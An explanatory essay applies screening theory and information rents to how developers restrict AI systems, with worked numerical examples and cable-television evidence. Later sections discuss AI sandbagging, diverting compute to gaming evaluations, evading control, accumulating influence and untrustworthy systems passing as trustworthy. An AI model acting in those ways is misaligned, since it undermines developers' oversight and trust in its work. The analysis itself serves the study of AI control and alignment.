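# Restricting the deployment of capable AI models as a way to limit information rents

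## What is an information rent, and why would a principal accept less work to reduce it?

Screening theory is the part of economics that studies contracts between a principal, who delegates work, and an agent, who does the work and knows something the principal does not. This may be the cost of the work, the agent's ability, or how far the agent's wishes differ from the principal's. Economists call this private characteristic the agent's type. A landlord who lets a field to a tenant is a principal, and so is a defence ministry that buys aircraft without knowing what they cost to build.

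An agent that can do the work cheaply has a reason to hide this, because a principal who believes the work is expensive pays more, and the agent keeps the difference. An agent's information rent is the amount it gets above its minimum acceptable payoff because it could pass as another type, such as one with higher costs. The best-known result in the field is that a principal who cannot see the agent's type should often order less work than would be efficient, because a smaller order leaves the agent less to gain from hiding its type.

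Developers of artificial intelligence also forgo work that their systems could do. Limited affordances means giving an AI system fewer tools, permissions or resources than it could use. Trusted monitoring means having a weaker but more trusted system check the work of a stronger one. Withheld autonomy means requiring human approval for steps that the system could take alone. These restrictions resemble screening, because the developer often does not know exactly what the system can do, or what it would do unwatched. But the resemblance is easy to overrate, because an AI system's rent may not be a loss to anyone, and because developers put their tightest restrictions on capable systems, whereas the textbook principal cuts back the less capable agent. Judging the comparison requires the economic model of screening.

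### When the principal knows the type

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) builds the theory from a case with only two types of agent. A small numerical example illustrates it. Suppose that q units of work are worth 10q − q²/2 to the principal. The marginal value, which is what a little more work adds, is then 10 − q, so it starts near 10 and falls with each unit. The work costs a capable agent 2 per unit and a less capable agent 4. An agent paid t for q units, at a cost of c each, gets a payoff of t − cq. Neither type will work at a loss, so the payoff floor, the lowest payoff that the principal can impose on the agent, is zero for both.

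A principal that knows which agent it faces orders work until the marginal value falls to the agent's cost per unit. It orders 8 units from the capable agent (10 − q = 2) and 6 from the less capable one (10 − q = 4). These quantities are efficient, meaning that they maximise total surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of doing it), however the two sides divide it. The principal pays 16 for the 8 units or 24 for the 6, which just covers the agent's cost, and keeps the entire surplus of 32 with the capable agent or 18 with the less capable one. If the two types are equally likely, its expected surplus is 25.

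That is the known-type benchmark. Even here, where nobody is hiding anything, the less capable agent has the smaller order because its work costs more. A small order is therefore not evidence of screening. An order counts as distorted only if the principal moves it away from 8 or 6 to reduce information rents.

### Where the rent comes from

Now suppose only the agent knows its cost, and the principal knows only that each type has probability 1/2. If the principal still offers the same two contracts, 8 units for 16 and 6 units for 24, and lets the agent choose, both types choose the second. The capable agent would only break even on the first, but the second pays it 24 for work that costs it 12. The principal gets 18 from either type.

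The less capable agent would refuse the work unless the payment covered its cost of 4 a unit. The capable agent's cost is only 2 a unit, so it can keep 2 for every unit that the principal orders from the less capable agent. At 6 units, this gives the capable agent its profit of 12.

The principal can do a little better by paying the capable agent to reveal its type. It raises the payment for 8 units from 16 to 28. The capable agent now makes 12 on either contract, so a penny more would make it choose the larger one. The less capable agent would lose 4 on the larger contract, so it stays with 6 units for 24. This is called screening, which means offering options chosen so that agents of different types pick different ones and so reveal their types. The principal now gets 20 from the capable agent and 18 from the other, or 19 on average. Both types do the efficient amount of work, and total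 surplus is still 25, as in the benchmark. The difference of 6 between total surplus and the principal's average is the expected rent, which is 12 with probability 1/2.

The principal could not do better with a more elaborate procedure, such as a questionnaire or a longer menu. Laffont and Martimort prove this result, called the revelation principle: anything a principal can achieve through more elaborate communication, it can also achieve with one contract per type, written so that each type does best by taking its own. The principal can still change the quantities in those contracts.

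### Why the principal cuts the order

The rent depends on how much work the principal orders from the *less* capable agent, not on how much it orders from the capable one. The principal can therefore reduce the rent by ordering less work from the less capable agent, as the table shows. The capable agent's order stays at 8 throughout.

| Units ordered from the less capable agent | Surplus from the less capable agent | Rent of the capable agent | Expected total surplus | Principal's expected payoff |
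|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 25 | 19 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 10 | 24.75 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 6 | 22.75 | 19.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 21 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Cutting the less capable agent's work from 6 units to 5 reduces the surplus from that agent by only 0.5, because the sixth unit was worth little more than it cost. It also reduces the capable agent's rent by 2. The principal faces each type of agent half the time, so on average it loses 0.25 in surplus and saves 1 in rent. Cutting from 5 units to 4 loses 0.75 and again saves 1. A third cut would lose 1.25 to save 1, so the principal stops at 4 units.

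The final menu is 8 units for 24, or 4 units for 16. It lowers the capable agent's rent from 12 to 8 and raises the principal's expected payoff from 19 to 20.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), who found the same logic in how a monopolist designs a product line, explained why the first small cut always benefits the principal. At the efficient level, marginal value equals marginal cost, so a tiny reduction loses almost nothing (a "second-order" loss, in calculus terms), while the rent falls in proportion to the cut. This holds whatever the particular numbers, provided there is some chance that the agent is the capable type and a less capable type would otherwise get work.

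Cutting the less capable agent's order from 6 units to 4 costs that agent no money, since it breaks even at both. The capable agent ends up 4 poorer, even though its own order hasn't changed. On average the principal gains 1 and the agent loses 2, and the remaining 1 is the value of worthwhile work that is no longer done. The cut makes sense only for a principal who minds paying the rent. Laffont and Martimort point out that someone who gave equal weight to the principal's payoff and the agent's would keep the less capable agent's order at 6, because they would see the rent as only a transfer of money.

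### The general condition

The reasoning carries over to any pair of costs and any probability. Write V(q) for the value of q units, c₁ and c₂ for the capable and the less capable agent's cost per unit, and p for the probability that the agent is capable. The principal offers q₁ units for a payment t₁ and q₂ units for t₂. Four conditions limit what it can offer:

- t₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ t₂ − c₁q₂ (the capable agent does at least as well with its own contract as with the other)
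- t₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ t₁ − c₂q₁ (so does the less capable agent)
- t₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ 0 (the capable agent is willing to work)
- t₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ 0 (so is the less capable agent)

Adding the first two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0. Since c₂ is the higher cost, q₁ ≥ q₂, so every workable menu assigns the capable agent at least as much work as the less capable one.

Of the four conditions only the first and the last bite. If the less capable agent breaks even on its contract, the capable agent could take the same contract and make a profit, so the third condition holds automatically. The second, too, turns out to hold at the solution, because the less capable agent has no wish to pass for the capable one: in the example it would lose 8 on the contract for 8 units at 24. The first and last must hold exactly, since otherwise the principal could shave a payment and lose nothing. The less capable agent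 therefore gets zero, and the capable agent gets

rent = (c₂ − c₁) × q₂.

The principal's expected payoff is the expected surplus minus the expected rent:

p[V(q₁) − c₁q₁] + (1 − p)[V(q₂) − c₂q₂] − p(c₂ − c₁)q₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to each quantity to zero gives the two rules that define the solution. With V′ for marginal value, they are

V′(q₁) = c₁ and V′(q₂) = c₂ + [p/(1 − p)] × (c₂ − c₁).

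The principal orders work from the capable agent up to the point where marginal value equals cost, just as in the benchmark, so the most efficient type's order is not distorted. Ordering less would lose work worth more than it costs and save no rent, because no other type would gain by imitating the capable agent.

The rule for the less capable agent has an extra term, which lowers the order below the efficient level. Laffont and Martimort call the right-hand side a "virtual" marginal cost, a phrase they take from the economist Roger Myerson. It is the cost of another unit of work plus the cost of the extra rent that unit gives the more capable agent. In the example it is 4 + 1 × 2 = 6, and 10 − q = 6 gives the 4 units found above. The rent term grows with the gap between the two agents' costs and with the odds that the agent is the capable one. At p = 1/4 the principal would order 5⅓ units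 from the less capable agent, close to the efficient 6, while at p = 2/3 it would order 2.

### Shutting out the less capable type

If the capable type is likely enough, the principal orders no work from the less capable agent. In the example this happens once p reaches 3/4. Ordering a little work from the less capable agent yields a surplus of about 10 − 4 = 6 a unit, with probability 1 − p, but it also raises the capable agent's rent by 2 a unit, with probability p. The order is therefore worth placing only if 6(1 − p) is greater than 2p, that is, if p is below 3/4.

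If p = 0.8, a principal that deals only with the capable agent pays it 16 for 8 units, leaves it no rent, and has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. If the principal also ordered one unit from the less capable agent, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 25.1. The principal therefore does better by dealing only with the capable agent, even though each of the less capable agent's first six units would have been worth more than its cost.

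Laffont and Martimort state the condition in general form: the principal shuts out the less capable type when

p(c₂ − c₁)q₂ ≥ (1 − p)[V(q₂) − c₂q₂],

where q₂ is the quantity it would otherwise have ordered. The left side is the expected rent that the less capable agent's presence creates, the right side the expected surplus from dealing with that agent. Shutting out never pays, in their basic model, if the first sliver of work is of unlimited value. The payoff floor matters as well. If both types could earn some amount U elsewhere, the principal would have to match it in every contract, and a doubtful agent becomes less worth hiring. At even odds the principal in the example is better off employing both types as long as U is below 8. Above 8 it is better off with the capable one alone.

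In the model, the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knows the probabilities, can pay different amounts for different quantities, and keeps to the contract once the agent has chosen. A court can enforce the contract. Anyone applying the result to another setting has to check which of these assumptions still hold.

### Where the theory came from

The model developed through work on several problems, including Mussa and Rosen's study of which qualities a monopolist would sell to customers who differ in how much they value quality. The seller is the principal, the buyer's taste for quality is the type, and a buyer who values quality highly corresponds to the capable agent described above. That buyer can always choose the basic version instead of a better one. To prevent this at the prices it wants to charge, the seller makes the basic version worse than its intended buyers would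 be willing to pay for.

They also solved the case of a continuous range of tastes. Let θ be a buyer's taste, f(θ) the density of buyers with that taste, and 1 − F(θ) the share with a stronger one. An extra bit of quality for buyers at θ brings in θ from each of them, but the seller must then lower the price to everyone above. Its marginal revenue per buyer is θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), which is less than θ for all but the keenest buyer. Everyone below the top therefore gets too little quality, and some may get no product at all. (Where the expression fails to rise with θ, the seller may give a whole group of neighbouring types the same version.)

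Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied the problem to government regulation. Their principal is a regulator who does not know a firm's costs and sets prices and subsidies based on the costs the firm reports. The scheme must ensure that the firm makes no loss and gains nothing by misreporting. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit, and the weight on profit determines how much the regulator objects to the firm's rent. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with incomplete information*, derived the optimal quantity discounts for a monopolist and noted that their results are also relevant to income taxation. Laffont and Martimort later brought this literature together in a textbook.

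### A measured case: cable television

Many sellers offer a poor basic version, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do so to protect the price of the better one or because basic buyers want nothing more. Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, tried to measure the difference. They used data on 1,042 American cable systems from 1995, when most households that wanted many channels had one local supplier and satellite services held only 3.4 percent of the market. A household had to buy the basic bundle before it could add an "expanded" one, so each step up gave it higher quality. Of these systems, 72 offered three bundles, 240 offered two and 730 offered only one.

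Nobody can directly observe a bundle's quality, let alone the quality that would have been efficient, so Crawford and Shum inferred both. They assumed that each system behaved as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist would, that a household's benefit was its taste times the bundle's quality, and that costs rose with the square of quality. Then, for each market, they calculated the tastes and qualities that would produce exactly the prices and market shares in the data.

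Crawford and Shum's method treats the top bundle as efficient, but they estimated that the lower bundles fell short of the quality a competitive market would have supplied. In systems with three bundles, the middle one was at least 11.1 percent below that quality, and the lowest at least 30.3 percent below. In systems with two, the lower bundle was at least 44.7 percent below. These are minimums because Crawford and Shum compared each bundle with what would suit its least keen buyer, and the other buyers of the same bundle would have wanted more. They estimated that the shortfall in the two-bundle systems was worth slightly less than seven well-known networks combined, including CNN and the Discovery Channel.

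The main weakness of these numbers is that Crawford and Shum assumed the theory rather than testing it. In Kamas, Utah, 35 percent of households took the lower bundle, and its inferred shortfall is 14.9 percent. In Odessa, Texas, only 6 percent took it, and the shortfall is 25.3 percent. This pattern is expected if sellers care less about a small group of low-end buyers, but it was built into the calculation. The raw prices offer some support that does not depend on the model. In two-bundle systems, households paid $1.72 per channel for the lower bundle and $1.10 for the higher. However, this comparison treats all channels as equally good, which they are not, and sellers may have had other reasons for pricing that way.

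Crawford and Shum warn that the size of the shortfall depends on the cost curve they assumed. When costs rise more steeply, their appendix gives shortfalls of 53 and 63 percent for the three-bundle systems, instead of 11 and 30. The warning may be too strong, because the higher figures compare a bundle's quality with the number that measures the buyer's taste, which equals the efficient quality only under the original cost curve. If we use the efficient quality under the steeper curve instead, the averages in the same appendix again give shortfalls of about 11 and 30 percent.

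Regulation seems to have reduced the practice, though the evidence is thin. Where a local authority had registered to regulate cable rates, the shortfall in the lower bundles was about 24 percent smaller than average. When Crawford and Shum accounted for the likelihood that authorities step in where service is already bad, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

In a later study, *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019) estimated that cable quality from 1997 to 2006 was instead 23 to 55 percent higher than the social optimum. They attributed this to competition from satellite companies at the top of the market, and calculated that without that competition the cable monopolists would have degraded quality.

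The running example suggests why competition for the best customers would remove the principal's motive to cut the less capable agent's order. If the capable agent could earn 12 elsewhere while the less capable one still had no alternative, the principal would have to leave the capable agent 12 in any case. Cutting the less capable agent's order below 6 would save nothing, so the order would stay at its efficient level.

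## What would an AI's information rent be, and would it cost anyone anything?

A contractor or a cable company takes its rent in money, which someone else has to pay. An AI system has no bank account, and much of what it could gain by hiding its abilities has no obvious monetary value. If the principal loses nothing when the AI gets its rent, the principal has no reason to give up useful work to reduce that rent.

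Several parties to an AI service may have private information, and their rents are easy to confuse. Users know what the service is worth to them, and a developer that sells basic and premium versions screens them much as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist does its buyers. The developer knows its own costs, and perhaps more about its models' faults than customers or regulators do, so it may earn a rent at their expense. The AI system may have abilities or tendencies that its developer hasn't discovered. Whether restricting the system works as screening depends on the system's own rent, where the principal is the developer or a firm that deploys the system.

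### What "type" and "cost" mean when the agent is an AI

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) defines an AI agent's type as the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. The developer may be unsure of all of these. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this model by letting the type change over time.

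Bergemann and colleagues read an AI's "preferences" either literally, as whatever its training reinforced, or more loosely, as shorthand for consistent choices. Screening theory can work with either reading, because it needs only an agent whose behaviour depends on the consequences. The agent need not plan that behaviour. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when they are not being monitored.

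Cost is harder to translate, because an AI doesn't get tired and somebody else pays for its chips and electricity. An AI's cost for a unit of work is whatever it gives up, by its own preferences, to do it. This could be something like discomfort at acting against its bias, or computing capacity that it would have used for something else. The running example fits the second case quite well. Suppose a capable system needs 2 units of capacity for each unit of work and a less capable one needs 4. For each unit of work, a capable system that passes for the less capable type receives 4 units of capacity, uses 2 and has 2 left over.

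### Two conditions for a distortion

For private information to lead the principal to cut the less capable agent's order, a payoff floor must protect each type separately, and the rent must leave the principal worse off.

To see why the floor matters, suppose the agent has to accept the terms before it learns its own cost. The menu that kept both orders efficient, 8 units for 28 or 6 units for 24, left the capable agent 12 and the less capable agent nothing. The principal can now take 6 off both payments without affecting the choice between them. The capable agent then ends up with 6 and the less capable agent loses 6, so the average rent is zero. The principal collects the whole expected surplus of 25 and has no reason to cut anybody's work.

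An AI may not have a floor of this kind, since it can't resign and the zero point on a reward scale is arbitrary. Bergemann and colleagues allow a reward of minus infinity to represent a prohibition. But an AI may have other ways to respond to bad terms, such as refusing, doing poor work that nobody can tell from honest failure, or evading the developer's control. The better these alternatives are for the AI, the higher its floor.

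For the cost of the rent, let λ be what the principal loses for each unit of rent that the agent gets. The principal's expected payoff is then the expected surplus minus λ times the expected rent, and the rule for the less capable agent's order becomes

V′(q₂) = c₂ + λ × [p/(1 − p)] × (c₂ − c₁).

At even odds this gives 10 − q₂ = 4 + 2λ, so the order is 6 − 2λ until it reaches zero.

| Principal's loss per unit of rent (λ) | Units ordered from the less capable agent | Rent of the capable agent | Principal's expected payoff | Payoff if the order stayed at 6 |
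|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 22.25 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 7 |

If the principal pays the rent in money and cares only about its own payoff, λ = 1. Baron and Myerson's regulator gives some weight to the firm's profit, so its λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the capable agent gets the largest rent in the table, but the rent does the principal no harm. When λ is above 1, each unit of rent does the principal more than one unit of harm, and at λ = 3 the principal does better by excluding the less capable agent altogether.

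Outside AI, too, an agent's gain can differ from the principal's loss. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a principal offers agents a menu of statistical tests, and the menu both leaves the agents better off and improves the principal's statistical results.

### Reward in training

Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If a system prefers high scores, its information rent could be a higher score. Bergemann and colleagues call such rewards "unbounded" and "free", since raising them need not cost any money.

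They use these properties in an example with two AI agents. Both agents always prefer a "high" action, while the human wants them to take it in only one of two states. Each agent privately observes a high or a low signal. The designer asks both agents what they observed and scores each report by how well it predicts the other agent's report. An agent with the high signal expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. An agent with the low signal expects 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and another term in the reward cancels the agents' preference for the high action.

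In harder cases, where an agent might gain something else by lying, the designer multiplies the scores by a number large enough to outweigh that gain. This could be ruinously expensive if the rewards were money, but increasing a training reward only means using a larger number. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as different types of agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. In the running example, this means λ is zero and the less capable agent keeps its 6 units.

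They present the result as a benchmark, but practice differs from it. A reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. It also shapes the system that receives it, so a high score for poor work trains the system to do poor work. A designer who gives large rewards based on bad measurements will cause this harm even if the rewards cost no money.

### Resources diverted to the AI's own ends

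*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance evaluations without delivering the software the firm wanted. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task, which rises at a diminishing rate as it diverts more capacity.

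Here each unit the AI gains is a unit lost to production. Pinter also assumes that diversion anywhere in the economy raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. That probability is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it. In his main illustration, ξ is 5 and the loss destroys 99 percent of output. Three outcomes are possible, in which AI agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. In the mildest, production falls by only about 0.6 percent, but by his formula the probability of the common loss is still about 14 percent.

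The worse outcomes sustain themselves because the common loss would wipe out profits without changing the agent's score. When agents expect a loss, useful work is worth less to them, so they divert more and make the loss more likely. Prices have the opposite effect, because when AI agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable.

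The size of λ also depends on who the principal is. An individual owner in the model counts its own lost profit but treats the probability of the common loss as fixed, so it underestimates the harm diversion does to everyone else. Pinter shows that in the one-sector version, under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off. He finds the reverse in a two-sector example, because more AI capacity in one industry can raise prices in the other and draw that second industry's AI agents back to useful work.

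Such a cut would restrict AI, but it wouldn't be a distortion in the screening sense, because Pinter's owner already knows what the agent values and only lacks a way to enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent gains from its discretion. That gain would become an information rent only if the agent also knew something the owner didn't, such as how little capacity the useful work needs.

Nobody has good evidence on how large diversion is. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply fairly low diversion and little added risk. These answers are weak evidence, especially since the models are the kind of system being assessed.

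### Can the developer give the reward away?

The two models conflict less than they seem to, because the designer hands out the reward in the first, while the agent has to use up the firm's capacity to get it in the second. A developer who could grant the score directly might move from the second situation to the first.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes roughly this. The developer would give a system nearly the full reward for each task unless it caught the system undermining control, and would add a small bonus for good work. The developer would use the reward to compute a training update but would not apply that update to the deployed model, so the generous score couldn't reinforce bad habits in it. A system that cared only about the score would then have little to gain from cheating and a good deal to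 lose.

In that case λ might even be negative, because the developer benefits from the rent. The developer would have no reason to withhold the rent, let alone to cut useful work to prevent it.

The proposal depends on what the system wants. A desire for a high score takes little to satisfy. Redwood Research counts several other desires as taking a lot to satisfy, including desires to influence the deployed model, to disable monitoring, and to gain reward as a means to long-term power. It also concedes that satisfying the less demanding desires could make matters worse. If nine tenths of a system's unwanted motivation is a desire for reward and the rest is ambition, satisfying the desire for reward leaves mainly ambition to guide its behavior.

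*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the danger of superhuman AI, extends this point. It argues that an AI with many modest preferences and one unlimited preference would be insatiable, just as a person who needs only so much oxygen may never stop wanting to improve the world. The objection is logically sound, but it doesn't settle what a system will do while it is still too weak to act on the unlimited preference. Redwood Research limits its claim to that period and doesn't expect the method to work once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

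### Influence kept for later

Some rents look harmless when the agent collects them and cause trouble only when it spends them. This was at issue between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and in which some systems come to seek influence. Hanson read this as a forecast of agency failure on an enormous scale. For AI agents to leave people catastrophically worse off, he argued, their "agency rents" would have to be extremely high, and the large economic literature on principals and agents gives no reason to expect that. (Agency rents are a wider category than information rents and cover whatever an agent gains from its position.)

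Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In that scenario, people could keep gaining from each act of delegation and become richer overall. The harm comes later, when AI systems have accumulated enough to have more influence over the future than people do, or when some of them use what they have in a violent conflict.

In the running example, both could be right about their own part of the question. On the principal's best menu, the capable agent gets 8 of the surplus of 32 from its work. The principal keeps 24, so it still gains from hiring the agent. But if the agent saves its quarter every time and the principal spends most of its share, the agent will eventually own most of what anyone has saved. Agency models end with the agent's payoff of 8. They can help to estimate how much AI systems would accumulate, but they don't predict what the systems would do with it,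 so their modest rents are poor evidence against Christiano's scenario.

If he is right, influence has a λ well above 1, and the case for giving up useful work to limit it is much stronger than the case for limiting training reward. But nobody can get the value of λ from existing principal-agent models, because most assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that somebody can enforce the contract, and very few include an agent that reasons better than its principal.

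AI agents might also earn no rents at all. If many systems could do the same job, they might undercut one another until no rent was left, and any rent that survived would look more like monopoly profit. Even a principal that can't watch the work may be able to leave the agent no rent if it knows the agent's costs, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can punish bad results severely enough.

Private information weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose four agents, each equally likely to be either type, bid for a job of 6 units. If two or more are capable, they bid the price down to 2 a unit and nobody earns a rent. A quarter of the time, exactly one agent is capable and earns a rent of 12. The expected rent is therefore 3, compared with 6 when the principal faces a single agent and still orders 6 units. Competition between copies of one AI model might lower the expected rent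 further, because they all have the same costs. But copies with the same preferences may gain more by holding out together for a higher price.

### Promised payments

A developer could also pay an AI openly, in money, computing time or a donation to a cause it favours. The textbook assumption of λ = 1 looks most natural in this case, and the principal can also use inspection to reduce the rent. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) measures the rent as the payment minus the agent's internal cost. In its experiments, the rent generally fell towards zero as inspection became more informative, but the principal had to weigh that saving against the cost of inspecting.

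The sums may be tiny. An author at Redwood Research offered payment to a Claude model from the developer Anthropic in two trials. In one, the model chose a $50 donation to charity plus $5 for completing the task, and in the other it declined to choose. The author gave the $55 to the charity. The trials are weak evidence of what the model wanted, because in both it generally denied having preferences of its own. A system might deny having preferences because it has none, or because it expects the developer to disapprove if it claims any.

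Even a system with clear preferences would have good reason to doubt the offer. Developers routinely test models in invented situations and can train false beliefs into them. An AI can't own property or sue, so a developer could take the money back after receiving the work. The person making the offer may also lack the authority to honor it, as when an outside researcher promises something only the developer controls.

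The rent costs the principal more when the agent doubts that it will be paid. Suppose the principal covers the agent's costs immediately and promises the rent for later, and the agent believes the promise will be kept with probability π. The principal must then promise 1/π units for each unit of rent the agent expects, so λ is 1/π if the principal keeps its word. If π is 1/2, λ is 2 and the less capable agent's order falls to 2 units. If π is 1/3, λ is 3 and the order falls to zero.

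The developer also has doubts. It can immediately check some things, such as evidence that a model has been deliberately doing poor work, but not a promise not to seize control later. Different runs of the same model may not honour one another's agreements, and an AI might use the payment to gain the kind of influence that the developer wanted to prevent.

Small, immediate payments avoid some of these problems because neither side has to rely on a distant promise. For larger sums, one suggestion is a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the trustees, rather than trust the developer to pay years later, and it could not take the trustees to court.

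## Which agents does screening theory restrict?

In the running example, the principal cuts the less capable agent's order from 6 units to 4 and leaves the capable agent's order at the efficient level of 8. A developer that gives its strongest AI system the fewest tools does the opposite. Screening theory can explain that restriction only if the model is changed so that the principal restricts the capable agent.

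### The imitated type bears the distortion

The principal restricts whichever type of agent another type is tempted to imitate, because making the imitated type's contract less attractive makes imitation less profitable. In the standard model, the imitated type is the less capable agent, but ability itself doesn't determine which agent the principal restricts.

The distortion can also be an increase. Laffont and Martimort describe a variant in which the agent with the higher total cost has the *lower* cost for each additional unit. The gap between the two agents' costs narrows as the order grows, so the principal reduces the rent by ordering more than the efficient amount from the high-cost agent.

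With more than two types, the same agent can both imitate another and be imitated. If the example includes a third agent, with a cost of 5 a unit, and all three are equally likely, the efficient orders are 8, 6 and 5 units, and the principal's best menu is 8, 4 and 3. The principal orders 2 units fewer than is efficient from the middle agent because the most capable agent could imitate it. The middle agent also earns a rent of 3 because it could imitate the weakest.

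The theory therefore applies to some extent to fairly capable AI systems. A new system may be the strongest its developer has built and still look weaker than the developer thinks it might be. If it could be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in an evaluation, the developer has a reason to restrict it. But under the theory, the developer would lift the restriction once the system showed the highest ability the developer thought possible, whereas developers tend to tighten restrictions when evaluations reveal more ability.

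The most capable type may also lose autonomy for a reason unrelated to its information rent. In Tian's model, the type that starts out highest normally faces no distortion from information rents. The developer may still have to restrict it, because the developer can't see what the system does with its access and has only limited means of rewarding obedience.

### A capable agent with somewhere better to go

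The example so far gives both agents the same outside option, a payoff of zero. Martimort and Stole point out that the textbook treatment makes this assumption for every type of agent, and that competition from rival principals is one reason to drop it. A capable AI system might have a better outside option than a weak one because it is better at evading control.

The table keeps the less capable agent's floor at zero and raises the capable agent's, with the two types again equally likely.

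| Capable agent's outside option | Units ordered from the less capable agent | Units ordered from the capable agent | Rent of the less capable agent | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 19.75 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| 18 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 15.75 |
| 22 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If the capable agent's outside option is worth 8 or less, it makes no difference, since the agent already gets 8. If it is worth 10, the principal has to leave the capable agent 10 anyway, so the principal can order up to 5 units from the less capable agent before imitating that agent becomes worth more than 10. If it is worth between 12 and 16, both agents do the efficient amount of work.

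When the capable agent's outside option is above 16, the less capable agent is tempted to imitate the capable one, rather than the reverse. With an outside option of 18, the capable agent would want 34 for its 8 units. The less capable agent could do those 8 units at a cost of 32, so it would take the same contract and make a profit of 2. A ninth unit costs the capable agent 2 and the less capable agent 4. If the principal orders 9 units for 36, the capable agent still makes 18 and accepts, while the less capable agent would make no profit by imitating it. The principal never orders more than 10 units, because the surplus lost on another unit would outweigh the rent saved. The less capable agent therefore earns a rent once the capable agent's outside option passes 20.

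The capable agent is now the imitated type, as the rule requires, but the distortion gives it too much work instead of too little. Sappington and Lewis (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, named this pattern, in which one temptation counteracts the other. Laffont and Martimort find it in a government that wants to shrink its workforce but doesn't know which workers are productive. The productive ones could do well in private firms, so the government has to make them a generous offer, and less productive workers want the same terms. In the case Laffont and Martimort work through, the government keeps more of its productive workers than it would if it knew who they were.

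The last row of the table is an exception. Once the capable agent's outside option exceeds 25, any contract good enough to attract it would leave the less capable agent so much that the principal prefers not to hire the capable one. A principal that knew the agents' types would keep hiring the capable agent until its outside option reached 32, so private information excludes it between 25 and 32. Laffont and Martimort describe a similar result for an electricity network that lets its keenest customers leave for another source of supply. This result does little to explain restrictions on AI, because the excluded agent takes its outside option. A developer would be unlikely to choose that outcome if the outside option were escaping the developer's control.

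With many types, the two temptations can meet at intermediate types. *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) found that these types may then earn no rent or get no work. The principal may also have to give several neighbouring types the same contract. According to *On Countervailing Incentives* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995), whether types share a contract depends on how the agent's payoff varies with its type. Each type gets its own contract if the payoff rises to a single peak and then falls, but some types may have to share one if it falls and then rises.

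### Types ordered by appetite for access

Types needn't differ in ability. In Laffont and Martimort's model of insurance, customers differ in how likely they are to have accidents, which the insurer can't observe. High-risk customers would like the cheaper policy meant for low-risk ones. To deter them, the insurer makes that policy cover only part of the loss, and it sells full cover to the high-risk customers. The restriction therefore falls on low-risk customers, whom the insurer would rather have.

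Something similar could happen if an untrustworthy AI system can pass as a trustworthy one. Suppose both have the same ability, each unit of work requires a unit of access to the developer's tools and data, and the work costs either system 4 per unit. The untrustworthy system also gets a private benefit of 2 from each unit of access, which lowers its net cost to 2. Each unit of its access does h of harm to the developer. If h is zero, this is the same as the running example, with the trustworthy system in place of the less capable agent.

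| Harm per unit of untrustworthy access (h) | Untrustworthy system, type known | Trustworthy system, type known | Untrustworthy system, type hidden | Trustworthy system, type hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When h is 2, the harm exactly cancels the untrustworthy system's private benefit, and a developer that knew the types would order 6 units from each. If the types are hidden, the developer's best menu is 6 units for 20 or 4 units for 16. The untrustworthy system takes the first option and the trustworthy one takes the second, so the developer gives more access to the system it trusts less.

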